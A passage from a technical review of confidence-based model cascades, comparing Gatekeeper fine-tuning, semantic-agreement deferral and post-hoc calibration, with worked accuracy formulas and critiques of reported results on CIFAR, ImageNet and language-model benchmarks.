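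Gatekeeper increased this correlation, and deferral improved as α fell. This suggests that the method can work on free text as well as on questions with a single answer. But the result depends on scores from Gemini, and Rabanser and colleagues note that a language model can make mistakes when judging answers. The score also measures agreement with the reference, which is not quite the same as factual accuracy. If a photograph shows a dog on a beach and the reference caption mentions only the dog, an accurate caption about the waves could get a low score.

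### Answers with more than one correct wording

The training loss has a similar problem, since it can treat a correct paraphrase as a series of mistakes. If the reference caption is "a man riding a bicycle" and the model predicts "cyclist" instead of "man", the loss reduces the model's confidence at that word. The model may then have low confidence in its wording even when it has identified the image's content correctly, and the cascade may defer good captions.

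Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, instead had several small models answer each question and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Their cascade picks the answer with the highest average similarity to the others and keeps it if that average is above a threshold. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between answers A and B, 0.4 between A and C, and 0.5 between B and C. The averages are 0.65 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.45 for C, so the cascade picks B with a confidence of 0.70.

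They compared this with confidence based on token probabilities, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the large model. The table gives the quality of each cascade's answers when it could use 40% of the large model's computation.

| Task and measure | Agreement in meaning | Token confidence | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD), accuracy | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
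| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail), word overlap with a reference | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French–English translation, similarity to a reference | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Short factual questions (TriviaQA), accuracy | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |

Agreement did better on the first three tasks, but only slightly on summaries and translation. When Soiffer and colleagues used measures that need no reference text, the two methods tied on summaries and nearly tied on translation. The agreement-based cascades still reached nearly the large model's quality faster, taking 3.9 seconds per summary instead of 5.0.

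Token confidence performed best on TriviaQA, where answers are usually only one to three tokens long. Most of the small models did poorly, and the models disagreed so often that disagreement was not a useful sign of which questions to defer.

Part of the advantage on the other tasks came from having several answers to choose from, which can improve quality even without deferral. One experiment removed this effect. The researchers always used the answer of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and ran a weaker model, with 0.5 billion, only to see whether it agreed. On German–French translation, the average quality across all deferral ratios was 0.631 with agreement, 0.626 with token confidence and 0.613 with random deferral. Agreement's gain over random deferral was about a third larger than token confidence's, but the second model also added about a third to the number of parameters the cascade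 ran for each input.

None of the models in this comparison were fine-tuned with Gatekeeper, so it does not show which method would work better after fine-tuning. Agreement needs no training and works when only the models' text output is available, but it requires at least two small models, and running them one after another can cancel out the time savings. Gatekeeper needs training data and access to the small model's parameters, but adds no computation when the cascade runs.

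## Independent tests and the accuracy of the whole cascade

Fine-tuning with Gatekeeper can raise deferral performance, s_d, while making the small model less accurate. One formula combines the two effects. It is not in the Gatekeeper paper, but it follows from the paper's definitions.

### When better deferral makes the cascade worse

Let p_s be the small model's accuracy and p_l the large model's. Averaged over all deferral ratios, random deferral gives an accuracy of (p_s + p_l)/2. Ideal deferral adds p_s(p_l − p_s)/2, and a real cascade achieves a share s_d of that gain. Therefore

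average cascade accuracy = (p_s + p_l)/2 + s_d · p_s · (p_l − p_s)/2

Suppose the large model's accuracy is 0.8, the small model's is 0.6, and s_d is 0.5. The cascade's average accuracy is then 0.700 + 0.030 = 0.730. Now suppose fine-tuning raises s_d to 0.9 but lowers the small model's accuracy to 0.5. The average falls to 0.650 + 0.0675 = 0.7175, even though deferral has improved. Perfect deferral would raise it only to 0.725. With an s_d of 0.9, the small model would need an accuracy of at least about 0.53 for the cascade to match the original.

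However, an operator runs a cascade at one deferral ratio, and the better choice depends on that ratio. The table below continues the example, with the simplifying assumption that each cascade achieves the same share of the ideal gain at every ratio.

| Deferral ratio | Cascade accuracy before tuning | Cascade accuracy after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.670 | 0.614 |
| 0.4 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
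| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.785 |
| 0.6 | 0.760 | 0.788 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The tuned cascade is less accurate than the original at deferral ratios below about 0.43 and more accurate above that. When the cascade defers few inputs, the small model answers most of them, so its accuracy matters most. Deferring the right inputs matters more once the cascade can defer as many as the small model gets wrong. In this case, an operator who can defer only 20% of inputs is better off with the original model, and one who can defer half is better off with the tuned one.

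*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) gives a simpler rule for a cascade with a fixed threshold. The cascade's accuracy equals the small model's accuracy, plus the share of all answers that deferral corrects, minus the share that it makes wrong. If the small model gets 70 of 100 inputs right, and deferral corrects 18 wrong answers but makes 3 right answers wrong, the cascade gets 85 right. A cascade can therefore be less accurate than its small model only if the large model does worse than the small one on the deferred inputs.

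### A rebuilt Gatekeeper cascade

In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (August 2026), Pallavi Mitra, Jai Kushwaha and Felix Bießmann rebuilt Gatekeeper for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used the same kinds of models as Rabanser and colleagues, fine-tuned the small one for 30 passes through the data at each of five values of α, and kept the threshold at 0.7.

| Configuration | CIFAR-10: s_d | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: s_d | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
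|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned small model alone | 0.674 | 0.752 | 0.496 | 0.357 |
| Cascade, α = 0.1 | 0.861 | 0.584 | 0.986 | 0.687 |
| Cascade, α = 0.3 | 0.788 | 0.878 | 0.804 | 0.708 |
| Cascade, α = 0.5 | 0.743 | 0.900 | 0.748 | 0.729 |
| Cascade, α = 0.7 | 0.731 | 0.910 | 0.714 | 0.737 |
| Cascade, α = 0.9 | 0.686 | 0.922 | 0.667 | 0.744 |
| Large model alone | – | 0.941 | – | 0.771 |

In the first row, s_d measures how well the untuned model's confidence would work for deferral, and the accuracy is that model's own, without deferral.

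The results confirm that a lower α improves deferral performance. But on both datasets, the cascade with the best deferral performance was the least accurate, and accuracy rose with every increase in α.

The worst result was for α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, where the cascade got 41.6% of the images wrong, more than the untuned small model did on its own. The large model gets only 5.9% wrong, so the small model must have misclassified at least 35.7% of the images with a confidence of 0.7 or more and therefore not passed them to the large model.

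This is surprising, since a low α is meant to reduce confidence in mistakes. It can happen even when s_d is high, because s_d depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If every right answer scored above 0.95 and every wrong one scored between 0.7 and 0.95, the ranking would be perfect, but a threshold of 0.7 would defer nothing.

Using one threshold for every α makes the rows hard to compare, because Gatekeeper's scores shift with α and each cascade probably deferred a different share of images. Mitra and colleagues give that share only for the α = 0.9 cascades, which they chose for further tests. A fairer comparison would set the threshold separately for each α so that all the cascades deferred the same share.

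A better threshold would have helped at α = 0.1, but the small model had also become less accurate. It got at least 35.7% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong, so its accuracy was at most 64.3%, down from 75.2%. By the formula above, the cascade's average accuracy across all deferral ratios was no more than about 0.874, whereas an untuned small model would give 0.894.

A low α can help more on CIFAR-100, because the untuned model's confidence was a poorer guide and s_d roughly doubled. By the same formula, tuning with α = 0.1 raised the cascade's average accuracy if the small model's own accuracy, which was 35.7% before tuning, stayed above about 29%. Mitra and colleagues don't report whether it did.

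### What the comparison leaves open

The study doesn't report the accuracy of a cascade with an untuned small model, which is needed to tell whether Gatekeeper helped. The cascades with α = 0.9 come close to the large model's accuracy, but one with an untuned small model might too.

By the formula, the rise in s_d at α = 0.9 would increase average cascade accuracy by roughly 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 if fine-tuning left the small model's accuracy unchanged. On CIFAR-100, a drop of about 2.4 points in the small model's accuracy would cancel the gain. Mitra and colleagues also do not report how much results vary across training runs, so the rise in s_d on CIFAR-10, from 0.674 to 0.686, could be due to chance.

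Their energy figures are harder to accept. They report that the cascade with α = 0.9 cut estimated carbon emissions to about a tenth of the large model's on CIFAR-100, from 0.295 to 0.029. But that cascade deferred 78.7% of clean images. The small model alone accounts for 0.042, so the cascade should have produced about

0.042 + 0.787 × 0.295 = 0.274

which is 93% of the large model's emissions. The reported figure is even lower than the small model's own, although the cascade runs the small model on every image.

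The CIFAR-10 figures have a similar problem. Mitra and colleagues report a saving of about 40%, but with 50.5% of images deferred, the same calculation gives emissions 11% above the large model's. The large model's emissions were also six times higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though the two networks are almost identical and the images are the same size. The reported savings are probably an artefact of how the researchers measured emissions.

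### Damaged images

Mitra and colleagues also tested the cascades with α = 0.9 on damaged copies of the test images. They used 19 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Both models had trained only on clean images.

Noise did the most harm. On CIFAR-10, it reduced cascade accuracy from 92.2% to between 38% and 58%, depending on severity, and s_d fell from 0.686 to about 0.35. At the mildest level, the large model was still 84% accurate and the small one 67%. The large model could have corrected many of the small model's mistakes, but the small model's confidence no longer separated them well from its correct predictions. Mitra and colleagues estimate that poor deferral lowered the cascade's accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

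These numbers don't fit together perfectly. The cascade's highest accuracy under noise, 0.58, is below the 0.67 that the small model reached alone at the mildest noise level. If both figures refer to the same small model, the large model must have been less accurate than the small one on the deferred images, which is unlikely given its 17-point lead overall. The fall in s_d is better evidence that noise disrupts deferral, because s_d does not depend on the threshold.

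On CIFAR-100, the large model also failed. Cascade accuracy fell from 0.744 to about 0.46 under the mildest noise and to about 0.10 under the most severe. Under the most severe noise, neither model classified more than about a tenth of the images correctly, so no choice of images to defer could have restored the cascade's accuracy. Simulated weather did less damage, with accuracies of 0.42 to 0.68 on CIFAR-100 and 0.75 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10.

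A third problem appeared in sequences of 30 frames in which an image gradually deteriorates. Accuracy fell to between 0.80 and 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.51 and 0.59 on CIFAR-100. The cascade should have deferred more as the images got worse, but its deferral ratio fell from 0.505 to between 0.34 and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.787 to between 0.59 and 0.62 on CIFAR-100. The small model had become more confident, or at least its confidence stayed above the threshold more often, on images it was worse at classifying.

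The cascade's predictions also changed less from one frame to the next, by up to 76% with simulated weather on CIFAR-100. An operator who watched only costs and how stable the answers were would think the cascade had improved. The operator would need to check some answers against correct labels to notice the failure.

These tests give reason for caution about confidence-based cascades in general, but they don't show whether Gatekeeper makes the problem better or worse. They include no untuned cascade for comparison, and at α = 0.9 the penalty on confident mistakes has only a tenth of the loss's weight.

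### Calibrating after training instead

An alternative is to leave the small model unchanged and adjust its confidence scores afterwards. This can't reduce the model's accuracy, but most such adjustments can't improve deferral by themselves, because they keep the scores in the same order. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) adds that isotonic regression can leave an operator with fewer deferral rates to choose from. This method applies a non-decreasing step function to the scores, so inputs on the same step get the same score and must be kept or deferred together.

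In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used calibration to estimate where the large model has an advantage. They calibrated both models on a set of labelled examples and grouped the examples by the small model's confidence. For each group, they subtracted the small model's average confidence from the large model's. The small model answers new inputs that fall into the groups with the smallest differences, and the cascade defers the rest to the large model. After this preparation, the cascade needs only the small model's confidence to decide whether to defer an input.

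This rule can do better than an ordinary threshold if the small model is least confident on inputs that the large model also gets wrong.

On ImageNet, calibration made almost no difference, because the small model was already well calibrated. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the calibrated rule beat a learned router, and it was more accurate than the uncalibrated version on all five datasets, which covered coding, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

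Hao and colleagues measured the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that the cascade closes, averaged over all budgets. Random deferral scores 0.5. If the budget is the deferral ratio, the score equals 0.5 + s_d · p_s / 2. With a small model that is 70% accurate, an s_d of 0.5 would give a score of 0.675, and perfect deferral would give 0.85. The Llama cascades scored about 0.70 on MMLU and 0.75 on GSM8K, and the ImageNet cascade scored 0.80.

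The ImageNet score fell to 0.64 under the most severe noise, 0.60 under motion blur and 0.54 under fog. A score of 0.54 is not much better than random deferral, although Hao and colleagues describe their method as robust. Deferral therefore also gets worse on damaged images when the small model has not been fine-tuned with Gatekeeper.

Hao and colleagues also combined two image models of similar size, each about 82% accurate, and reached up to 90% accuracy. For each image the combination got right, at least one of the models must have been right, so many of their mistakes were on different images. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the small model makes every mistake the large one makes, which would not hold for such a pair. Hao and colleagues neither tested nor cited Gatekeeper.

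Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, applied isotonic regression to a cascade that extracts camera settings and similar details from search queries. The small model had 4 billion parameters and the large one 12 billion. Kotte reports that the cascade cost 31% less than the large model alone, with a slightly lower F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall), 0.91 instead of 0.932. But this cost calculation leaves out running the small model on queries that the cascade then defers. The reported figures imply a deferral ratio of about 0.53, and including the missing cost reduces the saving to about 13%.

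Kotte attributes most of the benefit to calibration, but some threshold on the original scores would have deferred the same queries. Calibration may have made that threshold easier to find. Kotte's comparison did not include Gatekeeper.

*AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Walmart uses to judge, on a five-point scale, how relevant advertised products are to customers' searches. It has three classifiers, with 184 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, which vote if none is confident enough.

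The researchers fitted a separate isotonic curve for each rating a model could predict, which can change the order of the scores. If a model is overconfident in the top rating and underconfident in a middle one, a confidence of 0.85 in the top rating might fall to 0.80, while a confidence of 0.80 in the middle one rises to 0.88. The cascade would then defer the top-rating prediction before the middle-rating one.

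| Calibration method | Calibration error | Cascade accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 88.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.040 | 88.5% |
| Platt scaling (fits an S-shaped curve) | 0.027 | 88.5% |
| One isotonic curve for all ratings | 0.012 | 88.5% |
| Histogram binning | 0.010 | 88.5% |
| A separate isotonic curve for each rating | 0.017 | 89.1% |

The method with the most accurate cascade did not have the lowest calibration error. The other four methods differed widely in calibration error but gave the same cascade accuracy, as one would expect if deferral depends mainly on the order of the scores.

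The largest model alone was 88.9% accurate, so the cascade matched it at about half the cost. The smallest model handled 74.5% of the cases and was 91.2% accurate on them, compared with 87.5% on all cases. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1.2 million labelled examples mattered far more than calibration, since the fine-tuned classifiers were about 20 points more accurate than GPT-4 without fine-tuning.

Rokon and colleagues cite Gatekeeper as an alternative that changes the training loss, but they did not test it. They preferred to calibrate after ordinary fine-tuning because this lets them update one model in the cascade without retraining the others.
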